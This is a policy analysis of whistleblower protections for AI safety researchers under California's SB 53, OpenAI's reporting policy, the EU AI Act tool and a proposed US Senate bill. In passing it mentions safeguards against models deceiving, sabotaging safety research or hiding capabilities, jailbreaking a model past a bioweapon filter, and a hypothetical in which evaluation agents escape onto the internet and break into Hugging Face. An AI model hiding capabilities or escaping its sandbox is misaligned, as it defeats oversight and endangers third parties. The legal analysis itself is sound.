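The first public accusation of this kind came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High risk for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but classified it as High as a precaution.

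*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. The group claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with High cybersecurity risk. These safeguards were meant to prevent models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities.

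OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53 and that the group had misread the framework. It accepted that the wording was "ambiguous" but said the system card had clarified it. According to the card, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has both High cybersecurity risk and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI's tests had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, and its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

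Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI policy group, thought the framework was unambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted the finding on autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

The Midas Project and OpenAI mostly agree about what OpenAI did but disagree about what its framework required, whereas the dispute over the missing biologists was about whether a test had happened. The model's autonomy matters only if OpenAI's reading of the framework is right. In that case, whether OpenAI complied depends on the autonomy tests, and OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes.

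OpenAI treated two uncertainties about GPT-5.3-Codex differently. It couldn't show that the model was able to automate cyberattacks, but assumed that it was. It also couldn't show that the model had long-range autonomy, and concluded that the extra safeguards were unnecessary. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as the cost of the safeguards or the quality of the autonomy tests, but Nolan's article doesn't report one.

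Given the ambiguity, a court might decide that OpenAI's reading was fair and that the company had complied. If not, OpenAI could still argue that its public statements were reasonable and made in good faith. An employee who had taken the Midas Project's side in a report to the Attorney General would probably have kept her protection whichever way the court ruled. She would need only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation, and a lawyer who had read the same documents agreed that there was one.

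If the system card changed the framework instead of explaining it, OpenAI may also have had to publish a revised framework and justify the change within 30 days. Evidence from inside the company could help settle whether the card changed the framework. For example, if staff spent January preparing the extra safeguards for the first High cybersecurity model, that would suggest they had read the framework as the Midas Project did.

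Both critics had reason to dislike OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported that the company had subpoenaed them for private communications about SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to preserve evidence for its litigation with Elon Musk. The critics' motives matter less than an anonymous source's would, since anyone can read the framework and the system card.

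The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. The allegation against OpenAI remains unproven.

### OpenAI's reporting policy

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), published on 12 January, is broader than SB 53. It covers employees, interns, the "extended workforce" and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. To raise a safety concern, they need only reasonably believe that the company should address it further. They don't have to identify a violation or a threat to 50 people, and they lose protection only if they know their report is false or misleading.

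Anyone covered by OpenAI's policy can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which the company introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). The Compliance team runs the line and can exchange messages with the person who reported. OpenAI states that it cannot access metadata that would identify that person. The policy also allows people to go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first, and mentions the Attorney General's hotline.

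OpenAI handles reports of misconduct and safety concerns differently. If someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, assigns an investigator to collect documents and interview people, and normally provides an update within 30 days. If someone reports a safety concern, Compliance and subject experts consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may conclude that OpenAI is already handling the matter properly as a business decision, or refer it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. OpenAI does not regard this review as a formal investigation.

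The lighter process makes some sense when two researchers disagree about what a test result means, because neither has done anything wrong and an investigator used to looking for fraud may not be much help. But a review of who made a decision can easily miss that the decision was bad. The researcher who thought GPT-4o's persuasion rating should be "high" might have learned from such a review only that the right people had considered the matter and disagreed.

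Under the policy, the skipped biology test could count as either a safety concern or misconduct. The policy lists noncompliance with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, which would get the lighter review. But it also counts violations of law as misconduct, and noncompliance with the framework has been a violation of law since January 2026. An OpenAI employee who reported a skipped test would therefore have reason to mention SB 53. The policy's earlier version (OpenAI, 2024) listed any violation of company policy on the safe development of AI as reportable. Under the new version, such violations are misconduct only if they are intentional or unlawful.

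OpenAI's published policy also promises less feedback on safety concerns than SB 53 seems to require. Someone who reports a concern anonymously will hear when the review is finished, while the law entitles covered employees to monthly updates. OpenAI may send monthly updates anyway, and calling its investigation a review probably wouldn't exempt it from the requirement.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's 2024 policy for sending reports through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Compliance now runs the reporting line, but Legal still helps handle reports of violations. The policy also treats leaking to the media and using unapproved communication channels as misconduct, and OpenAI expects people to report colleagues who do either.

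The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin organisation that supports AI insiders, points out that internal reporting policies rarely create legal rights that employees can enforce, since most American technology workers can be dismissed at will. It also cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that internal reporting may increase the risk. But the figure doesn't show this unless we know what share of all whistleblowers report internally. If 95% do, they suffer retaliation about half as often, per person, as those who go straight outside the company.

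### Policies at the other companies

In July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign calling on AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), a German group, said that OpenAI was the only leading AI company that had published its policy, and that it did so only after the scandal over its exit agreements. The campaigners also wanted evidence that the policies worked. One company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch declined to name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

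Anthropic published part of its policy that December. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers suspected breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic also describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. Neither Meta nor Google's parent, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about publishing their policies. In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, xAI said its policy was private because it "only applies to xAI employees".

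The table compares what the companies have disclosed about how they handle AI safety concerns. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are current as of late 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Anonymous route | Integrity Line | For breaches of its safety framework | Not published | Not published | Not published |
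| Recipient | Compliance, managers and others | Responsible Scaling Officer, under its 2024 framework | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Investigator | Compliance, Employee Relations or Security for misconduct; Compliance and experts review safety concerns | Not named in the 2024 framework | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| People covered | Staff, contractors and others providing services | People working for Anthropic | Not published | Not published | xAI employees |
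| Protection for good-faith error | Yes, if the belief was reasonable | General ban on retaliation | Not published | Not published | Not published |

All five companies are almost certainly large frontier developers, so SB 53 now requires each of them to give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns and to tell them about their rights, either with a workplace notice or in writing every year. It doesn't require the companies to publish their policies. A researcher deciding whether to join xAI, like anyone else outside the company, can't compare its protections with OpenAI's.

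Under Anthropic's 2024 framework, reports normally went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework. The framework sensibly required a way to take reports about that officer to the board. However, the published part of Anthropic's reporting policy is narrower than OpenAI's. It is well suited to reporting a skipped biology test, but less useful to someone who thinks the framework requires the wrong tests.

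The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. Anthropic nevertheless publicly supported SB 53. Transformer found that no individual AI company had openly opposed the bill, although some trade associations had.

### What surveys show about employees' trust

There is little good evidence on whether employees know about these channels or trust them. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign's appeal, claims that many employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy. The claim is plausible, but it is hard to give it much weight without knowing how many people AIWI asked and how it found them. If a campaign wrote to 2,000 employees and 36 of the 60 who replied distrusted their company's channel, it could truthfully announce that 60% of respondents were distrustful,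 although they would make up less than 2% of the people it contacted. Distrustful employees might also be more likely to reply to a whistleblowing group, or more afraid to.

Gantt mentions an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and other companies said they worried about their employers' approach to AI. He doesn't describe the survey's sample or method. People can also worry about AI and still trust the reporting channel, or distrust the channel without worrying about AI.

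In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute published five companies' answers to a questionnaire that offered fixed choices, such as having a public policy, a private one or none. Companies could decline to answer the questions on whistleblowing, and one did. A questionnaire is a reasonable way to find out whether a policy exists, but an employer can't reliably say whether a frightened tester would use it.

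Companies could provide better evidence by publishing how many reports they receive, how long they take to deal with them and how many lead to a change. None of the six companies AIWI compared did this. Such figures would still need careful interpretation, since a company that received no reports in a year might have very few problems, or its employees might not trust it enough to report them.

### What New York and Illinois add

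New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, unless Congress overrides them first. METR (2026), in a July update of Kodama and Chen's guide, describes the New York law as very similar to SB 53, with a more detailed framework and faster incident reports, but sets out separate whistleblower provisions only for California and Illinois. New York employees may get more help from the state's general whistleblower statute, Labor Law section 740, which already protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois largely copies California's rules for risk-assessment staff but avoids the trap in California's list of permitted recipients by adding its emergency management agency. It also bars retaliation for disclosing any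 violation of the new law in good faith, and does not specify who must receive the disclosure. METR thinks this might protect someone who goes to the press. However, the Illinois duty to have a safety framework begins only in 2028, so skipping a test in 2027 would not breach that duty. From 2028, each large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it followed its framework, and a competent auditor should notice if ten days of testing never took place.

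## The European Union's anonymous reporting tool

A researcher who doubts an evaluation can also report it anonymously to the European AI Office. This part of the European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Commission opened the reporting channel on 24 November 2025, according to MLex's *New tool for whistleblowing on EU's AI law has launched, Commission says* (2025). Reports can concern American developers, because the act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Since August 2026, EU law has also protected many people who use the channel from retaliation, but that protection depends on where they work and which country's law governs their contract.

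### What insiders can report

According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the channel is for people "professionally connected" to the provider of a general-purpose model or of certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes a Commission list that includes current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and board members. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds contractors and suppliers, so many of the outside testers whom SB 53 leaves out can probably use the channel.

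Whistleblowers can use the tool to report violations of the AI Act and other harmful practices. It is especially useful to evaluation researchers because Article 55 of the act requires providers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced models, to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. A bad evaluation can therefore itself be a violation in Europe. A tester who knows only that a model was inadequately tested might struggle to name a violation in California, but can tell the AI Office that the testing fell short of Article 55.

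"State of the art" is vague, and the act sets no minimum number of days. The Code of Practice recommends twenty business days, but the code is voluntary. A company could argue, perhaps correctly, that a week of automated tests meets the standard.

PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that two other channels into the AI Office resemble the anonymous reporting tool but are poorly suited to insiders.

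| Channel | Who may use it | Anonymous | Takes reports about a general-purpose model's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a provider | Yes | Yes |
| Complaints tool | Individuals and organisations | No | No |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build products on another company's model | No | Yes |

A company that uses the downstream channel complains about its supplier under its own name. The Commission keeps the company's personal data for ten years after closing the file, and the supplier can get access to the file to defend itself.

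### How the anonymous inbox works

A reporter can write in any official EU language, attach documents, and leave out her name. The AI Office can post questions and news of the case in the tool's secure inbox, and she can answer there without identifying herself. In systems of this kind, the reporter usually receives or creates login details when she files the report, so staff don't need her email address or telephone number.

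A whistleblower's ability to reply matters a good deal when the report concerns an evaluation. An investigator who receives a score with no context will want to know which checkpoint the testers used, how many attempts they allowed and whether they turned off refusals. If the whistleblower could not answer, the AI Office might have to drop the case or ask the company questions so basic that the company would learn how little the office knew.

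The Commission describes the encryption as certified, but the tool's page does not explain its technical design. AIWI, which gave limited advice on the channel's policies, calls the platform ISO-certified but says it cannot verify the protections in practice. Encryption stops someone who intercepts the report, or steals a stored copy, from reading it without the key. It does not hide a visit to the website from an employer that monitors its laptops, or stop the employer from suspecting the only three people who had a document included in the report.

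According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case. It reports back on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Three designated staff members receive all the reports, according to AIWI, and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties.

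### What the AI Office can do with a report

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office can demand documents from a model's provider and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model itself. The office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Some went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned safety, security and independent external evaluations. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by 24 November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. There is no public evidence that a whistleblower prompted these requests or questions.

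Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €60 billion could be fined up to €1.8 billion, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. An order could help a worried tester more than a fine, since it might lead to a better test.

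The AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The unit is small for supervising every advanced model on the European market, but it should be able to understand a complaint about elicitation, which a general law enforcement office might struggle to do.

The Commission does not appear to have published figures on how many people have used the tool, so outsiders can't tell whether insiders trust it or whether reports have changed anything at a company.

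### Confidentiality and protection from retaliation

For just over eight months, the tool offered only confidentiality for most reports under the AI Act. Confidentiality makes it less likely that an employer will find out who reported it, but a whistleblower who is found out and punished needs legal protection to have a remedy. The Commission warned users, in a passage quoted by Creatives Unite, that they had no legal protection if an employer retaliated against them for breaching an NDA.

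This changed on 2 August 2026. Article 87 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the EU's general whistleblowing law to reports of infringements of the act. That law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), is usually called the Whistleblower Directive. It sets out what member states' own laws must achieve, so a dismissed researcher normally sues under national law, such as French or German law. Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the Directive in 2025, warned that some countries had implemented it poorly and might be slow to add the AI Act.

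To qualify for protection, a whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and fell within the Directive's scope. The Directive covers breaches that have occurred or are very likely to occur, and acts that are technically lawful but "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules. The latter could help a researcher whose company ran every required test, but in a way it knew would find nothing. A whistleblower who reports anonymously keeps her protection if she is later identified.

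Koivula and Koch thought it unclear whether the Directive would cover risks that arise only from using a model inside the company. Many of the most serious recent worries are about models used internally, including one of the two that broke into Hugging Face.

### Reporting inside, outside and in public

Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days, appoint an impartial person to follow it up and give feedback within about three months. Member states must encourage people to report internally first if the company can deal with the breach effectively and the whistleblower sees no risk of retaliation. But she can still go straight to a national authority or to an EU body such as the AI Office, and the Directive protects her equally either way.

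Unlike most American whistleblower law, the Directive also protects some disclosures to the public, including through the press. Under Article 15, a whistleblower can go public if she has told an authority, directly or after telling her employer, and has seen no appropriate action within the time allowed. She can go public immediately if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can also skip the authority if reporting to it would risk retaliation or be unlikely to succeed, perhaps because somebody might destroy the evidence. Koivula and Koch note that countries have implemented these rules differently, often treating public disclosure as a last resort.

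The time limits fit badly with the pace of AI releases. If a researcher reports a weak evaluation on 1 March and the company launches the model on 20 March, the AI Office may not have to answer her until June. To go to a newspaper before the launch, she would have to rely on one of the exceptions. The danger exception would be difficult for her to use, because her complaint is that nobody knows how dangerous the model is.

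### How the burden of proof shifts

A whistleblower who sues must prove that she reported and that she suffered a detriment, such as dismissal. The court then presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". Unlike California's presumption, this one does not depend on the employer acting within 90 days. But the Directive does not require California's higher standard of proof from the employer, so an employer with another plausible reason for its action might win more easily in Europe.

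The Directive also shields whistleblowers from liability for breaking secrecy or disclosing trade secrets if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. It does not excuse a separate crime committed to get the information, such as hacking into a colleague's account. No agreement, including an NDA or an arbitration clause, can waive these rights, according to a European Parliament summary.

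Despite confidentiality rules, authorities may have to disclose a whistleblower's identity in an investigation or court case, for instance to let the accused defend themselves. eucrim's *Whistleblowing Directive Published* explains that the authorities must tell the whistleblower beforehand and give their reasons in writing.

### The same report from Paris and San Francisco

Suppose an American company with offices in Paris and San Francisco sells a model in Europe and tests its hacking ability. The testers stop each attempt after ten minutes. The model succeeds in 5% of attempts within two minutes and in 20% within ten, and the rate is still rising when they stop. The company reports 20% as the model's ability. A researcher in each office has seen the curve of success rate over time and believes a determined attacker, who could let the model run all night, would do far better. Both send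 the curve to the AI Office through the tool.

The AI Office can treat the two reports the same way. Both describe a possible violation of Article 55 by a company selling a model in the EU, and both researchers can answer questions through the inbox. The researchers' situations differ if the company identifies and dismisses them.

The Paris researcher can sue in France. French whistleblowing law recognises reports made directly to the competent EU bodies. It also covers violations of EU law in general, so she shouldn't have to wait for France to add the AI Act to a list. Once she proves that she sent the report and lost her job, the company must justify the dismissal. It will probably say that it did not know who had sent the report, and her anonymity would make that more believable.

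An American contract probably wouldn't change this. Koivula and Koch think someone based in the EU is covered even under a non-EU contract. EU rules also generally prevent an employer from choosing foreign law to deprive someone who works in France of mandatory French protections.

The San Francisco researcher has no EU protection from retaliation unless, on the same authors' reading, EU law governs her employment contract. American law does not protect her well either. Neither SB 53 nor the trade-secret immunity lists foreign regulators as recipients, and section 1102.5 covers only breaches of American law, so a breach of the AI Act alone does not count. She could therefore lose her job and face a lawsuit for sending the same graph as her colleague in Paris.

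She could also send the evidence to an American authority. If the company promised in its safety framework to run tests until scores levelled off, she could report a violation of SB 53 to the Attorney General. If the 20% figure misled investors, she could go to the SEC, and AIWI notes that whistleblowers do not automatically lose SEC protection by reporting to Brussels. But the company might then argue that it dismissed her only for the report to Brussels, and would have done so even if she had never contacted anyone in the United States.

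A researcher may still think the tool worth using. AIWI compares it to the SEC's whistleblower programme, which people outside the United States use because they trust its confidentiality, expertise and powers. Unlike the SEC, however, the AI Office pays no rewards.

### A researcher in London

Many of Google DeepMind's researchers work in London, where the Directive does not apply. They can use the tool, but for protection they depend on Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. The Act protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show, among other things, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety. The obligation can arise under foreign law, so a London researcher could rely on Article 55 even though Britain has left the EU.

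Her difficulty would be that the AI Office is a foreign body. British law readily protects reports to an employer, a lawyer or a regulator prescribed by the government, but a report to the AI Office probably falls under the stricter rules for other recipients. She would have to reasonably believe that her allegation was substantially true, not act for personal gain, and show that reporting to the AI Office was reasonable. In most cases she would also need to have told her employer first, or have had good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence if she did. An NDA can't prevent a disclosure that meets these conditions. If her employer dismissed her, she would win a whistleblowing claim for unfair dismissal only if the disclosure was the sole or main reason, which is a harder test than California's.

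## The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

If the San Francisco researcher sent her graph to Washington instead of Brussels, she would have little federal protection unless the graph revealed a fraud on investors. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a US Senate bill, would protect AI employees who tell American authorities about a serious danger. LegiPlex's page on the bill lists H.R. 3460 as its identical companion in the House. The bill was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), almost eighteen months after Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it.

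### What an employee could report

The bill would protect reports about an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is any security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or other means. The employee would not have to show that the lapse was illegal or that it endangered the public. Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo, which warned that foreign actors could steal OpenAI's model weights, fits this definition well. He says the memo contributed to his dismissal, and he might have had a case if the bill had been law.

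Under the bill, an AI violation can be any breach of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The second meaning matters more to evaluation researchers. It has no casualty or damage threshold like SB 53's, so a tester could report a model that gives expert help with conventional explosives to a terrorist.

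*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from two groups that support the bill, recommends that Congress delete the words about an appropriate response. It argues that no other federal whistleblower law has such a condition, and that an employer could use any response, however cosmetic, as its defence. For example, the company whose tester jailbroke a model into helping with a biological weapon would cite the filter it added as its response, even though she thought anyone could evade it.

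Gitau and colleagues also say that she would have to show both the danger and the inadequacy of the response. This seems too pessimistic, because the bill protects anyone who "reasonably believes" that what she reports is a violation. Courts applying similar words in other statutes generally consider whether the employee really believed it and whether someone with her training and knowledge could have. If she got past the filter in ten minutes, she should meet that test even if the company's experts disagree with her. Deleting the words would still save her from having to argue the point, but it would not help a tester who knows only that a week was too short, since that tester has no specific danger to report.

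### Contractors and outside evaluators

Section 2(6) of the bill covers independent contractors and former contractors, along with current and former employees. Legal 500 and an analysis by Gitau and colleagues both list contractors among the people covered. However, an article by Sayidali and colleagues praised a later version for "extending protection to contractors as well as employees", which implies that the original left them out. Three people co-wrote both the analysis and the article.

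The bill's main limit is its definition of an employer, which includes only those who pay the person for her work. An outside tester may therefore be protected from the organisation that pays her but not from others.

| Tester | If the AI developer retaliates | If another employer retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancer whom the developer pays | Protected | Protected |
| Employee of an independent testing group | Not protected | Protected |
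| Unpaid red-teamer, who attacks models to find weaknesses | Not protected | Protected if she has a paid job elsewhere |

A METR researcher who told a congressional committee that OpenAI had misreported her results would have a claim against METR if it dismissed her. She would have no claim against OpenAI if it cut off her access to its models, even though OpenAI would have the stronger motive to punish her.

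Under the bill, employees could report to the Attorney General, the appropriate regulatory official, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor, or a colleague who they reasonably believe has the authority to investigate or act. The bill does not require the agency to be federal, so a report to California's Attorney General might count. It does not list journalists or outside safety researchers, so an employee who confided in METR without permission would gain no protection from it.

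### How a dismissed employee would make a claim

A dismissed whistleblower would first complain to the Department of Labor. The bill uses the procedure and burdens of proof from the federal whistleblower law for aviation, 49 U.S.C. 42121(b), so she would have to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal. If the department had not decided within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

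The aviation law gives employees only 90 days to complain to the department, and the bill makes no exception to this deadline. Legal 500 describes the bill as allowing six years to file a claim, but that limit applies to the lawsuit. An employee who relied on the six-year figure and waited a year could lose her right to complain, and with it her route to court.

The time limit for lawsuits is unclear. The bill forbids a lawsuit more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the employee learned the relevant facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues assume that the later of the first two deadlines applies. Under the literal wording, the earlier one applies, but then the ten-year limit would never matter, which is a good reason to think the drafters meant the later one.

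An employee who wins a retaliation case under the bill would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could waive or alter these rights, so a company could not use an arbitration clause to keep the dispute out of court. The bill offers no rewards like those the SEC pays to whistleblowers.

The bill's ban on waivers would stop a company from using an NDA to waive an employee's right to warn an official, but the company could still forbid her to criticise it in public. The bill's supporters often cite Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, but the bill would probably have helped him little. OpenAI threatened his equity because he would not sign, and the bill does not protect refusing to sign an agreement.

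The bill may also fail to protect employees who disclose trade secrets, because it covers only a "lawful act" of providing information. Federal trade-secret immunity covers reports to officials of a suspected violation of law, but the bill's definition of an "AI violation" includes failures to respond to a danger, which may not be illegal. A company could therefore argue that an employee who sent the Justice Department a confidential test report about such a danger had acted unlawfully and lost her protection. A court might well reject this argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but Congress could rule it out by extending the immunity to reports of any AI violation.

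### A warning before the Hugging Face break-in

Suppose an OpenAI safety engineer knows in late June 2026 that agents in a hacking evaluation have been reaching the internet, that the usual cyber filters are off, and that on-call staff saw an alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue. The next day she writes to the Justice Department that the test environment is unsafe. OpenAI fires her a week later, before anyone knows about the break-in.

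Sayidali and colleagues consider a similar case and rightly conclude that her protection under current law is unclear. Section 1102.5 requires reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law, and she had not yet seen an agent break into anything. SB 53 would cover her only if she had reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe on the scale it requires, which a judge might doubt. OpenAI was not a listed company, so Sarbanes-Oxley would not protect her.

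Under the bill she would have a much better case. She could say which agents had escaped, how they did it and what they could do to other people's computers, and she could cite the 27 June decision as a failure to respond. Mentioning hospitals or power companies as well as rival AI firms would help her show a danger to public safety or national security. She might also have reported a security vulnerability, if she reasonably thought that somebody could steal the models by the route the agents used.

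Her timing would matter. If she had written in late May, on the day her colleagues first saw agents on the internet, OpenAI could have answered that it had not had time to respond. If she had written in April with only a suspicion that the isolation was weak, her warning might have been too vague for protection under either law.

The bill would not require the Justice Department to do anything with her letter. It would help her get her job back, but the break-in might have happened anyway.

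### Amendments that supporters want

An employee who believes her NDA forbids her from contacting the government may never make a disclosure that the bill would protect. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. According to their summary, the GAO found that sweeping NDAs discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced. The report covered the actions of selected government agencies, so it is better evidence about NDAs in general than about AI companies.

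Gitau and colleagues propose to ban employers from imposing agreements that employees could reasonably understand as forbidding protected reports, as SEC Rule 21F-17 does for reports to the SEC. They also propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue per violation, but as drafted, the fines apply only to retaliation. Unless Congress extended them to the new ban, a company could impose an illegal NDA without risking a fine. Congress would also need to define a violation more carefully. If each of 4,000 employment contracts counted as one, a company with revenue of $60 billion could be fined up to $600 million per contract, or $2.4 trillion in total.

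To protect outside evaluators, they would cover anyone to whom a company has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. This would include METR's staff and many unpaid red-teamers, but not an academic who tests a publicly available chatbot on her own initiative and can lose her account for breaking the terms of service.

Gitau and colleagues call the Supreme Court's decision in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) directly analogous. The Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a listed company's private contractors. But those employees were suing the contractors they worked for, and the AI bill already gives evaluators a claim against their own employer. Protecting evaluators from the developer, which is only their employer's client or partner, would go further than *Lawson*.

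Such a rule might also lead developers to give fewer outsiders access, for fear of a lawsuit whenever they ended it. Congress could reduce this risk by letting developers end access for any reason except an outsider's report to an official, but developers and outsiders would then argue about the reason, as employers and employees do now.

Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to mention equity, because courts have disagreed about whether unvested shares count as lost pay. Suppose an employee earns $400,000 in salary and $1.5 million in shares each year, and wins her job back after a year. If only her salary counts, she gets twice that, or $800,000, which is less than half the $1.9 million she lost. If the shares count too, she gets $3.8 million. A court could make up some of the difference through compensatory damages, but she could not rely on that when deciding whether to report.

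Sayidali and colleagues would add a sentence to the bill that expressly defines equity clawbacks as retaliation. The bill already forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which a court could read as covering a former employee's vested shares. An express ban would be safer than relying on that reading, and it should also mention exclusion from tender offers.

The bill's restriction to federal law leaves a gap. A researcher who reports that her employer skipped a biology test promised in its safety framework is reporting a violation of California's SB 53. California would protect her, but the federal bill would do so only if the skipped test also left a substantial and specific danger unaddressed. Gitau and colleagues propose adding violations of state AI laws to the bill and listing state regulators and attorneys general as recipients of reports.

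They also propose protecting some disclosures to the public, on conditions much like those in the EU's Whistleblower Directive. They say protection for employees who go directly to the public would be unprecedented in the United States, but they overlook the air marshal who told a reporter about cancelled missions and won at the Supreme Court.

### Objections to broad protection

When AI companies object that whistleblower laws could expose trade secrets, supporters usually reply that a law can be limited to protecting reports to the government. That reply is weaker for this bill than for one that names a single specialist office, because an employee could send the details of a dangerous jailbreak to any of 535 senators and representatives, and the bill does not require them to keep the details secret. Congress could address the objection by directing the most sensitive technical reports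 to staff with secure systems, without narrowing the kinds of danger that people may report.

In September 2026, Senator Rand Paul objected on different grounds to another AI bill, Senator John Kennedy's proposal to require developers to build an emergency off switch into advanced models. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul thought such an open-ended requirement could affect search engines and medical software, and that Congress should understand the technology better first.

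The whistleblower bill is also broad, covering any employer and any federal offence committed during the use of AI. A shop assistant who reported her manager for falsifying wage records with a chatbot could apparently claim double back pay under it, but if the manager had falsified them by hand, she would have to rely on ordinary labour law. This is untidy, but much less burdensome than the requirement Paul opposed, because the shop would only have to refrain from punishing her, not build or test anything.

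In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), Justice Anthony Kennedy warned that an employee who knows he is about to be fired for poor performance could make an unfounded discrimination complaint, then call the dismissal retaliation. Partly for this reason, the Supreme Court required employees who claim such retaliation to prove that they would have kept their jobs if they had not complained. The AI bill uses the easier test that Kennedy feared would encourage weak claims.

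An employer that recorded an employee's poor performance before a tactical report has a reasonable defense, because it can show that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A report with no basis would also fail the reasonable-belief test. But the employer might spend a year and a good deal of money proving this. The 90-day presumption of retaliation that Gitau and colleagues want to copy from California would make the tactic somewhat more attractive.

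Mistaken reports are hard to avoid because few testers can be certain they are right before an investigation. A law that protected only employees who turned out to be right would therefore deter most of them too. The bill would allow some false alarms so that dangers are reported early. This tradeoff seems worthwhile when the report goes to an official who can check it privately.

### Larger AI bills and the future of state law

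The whistleblower bill contains no clause overriding state laws (known as pre-emption), and an employee could use it alongside SB 53. Other federal proposals could remove some of the protections SB 53 gives her.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order cannot block states. An order can lead to lawsuits and put federal grants at risk, but it does not repeal SB 53.

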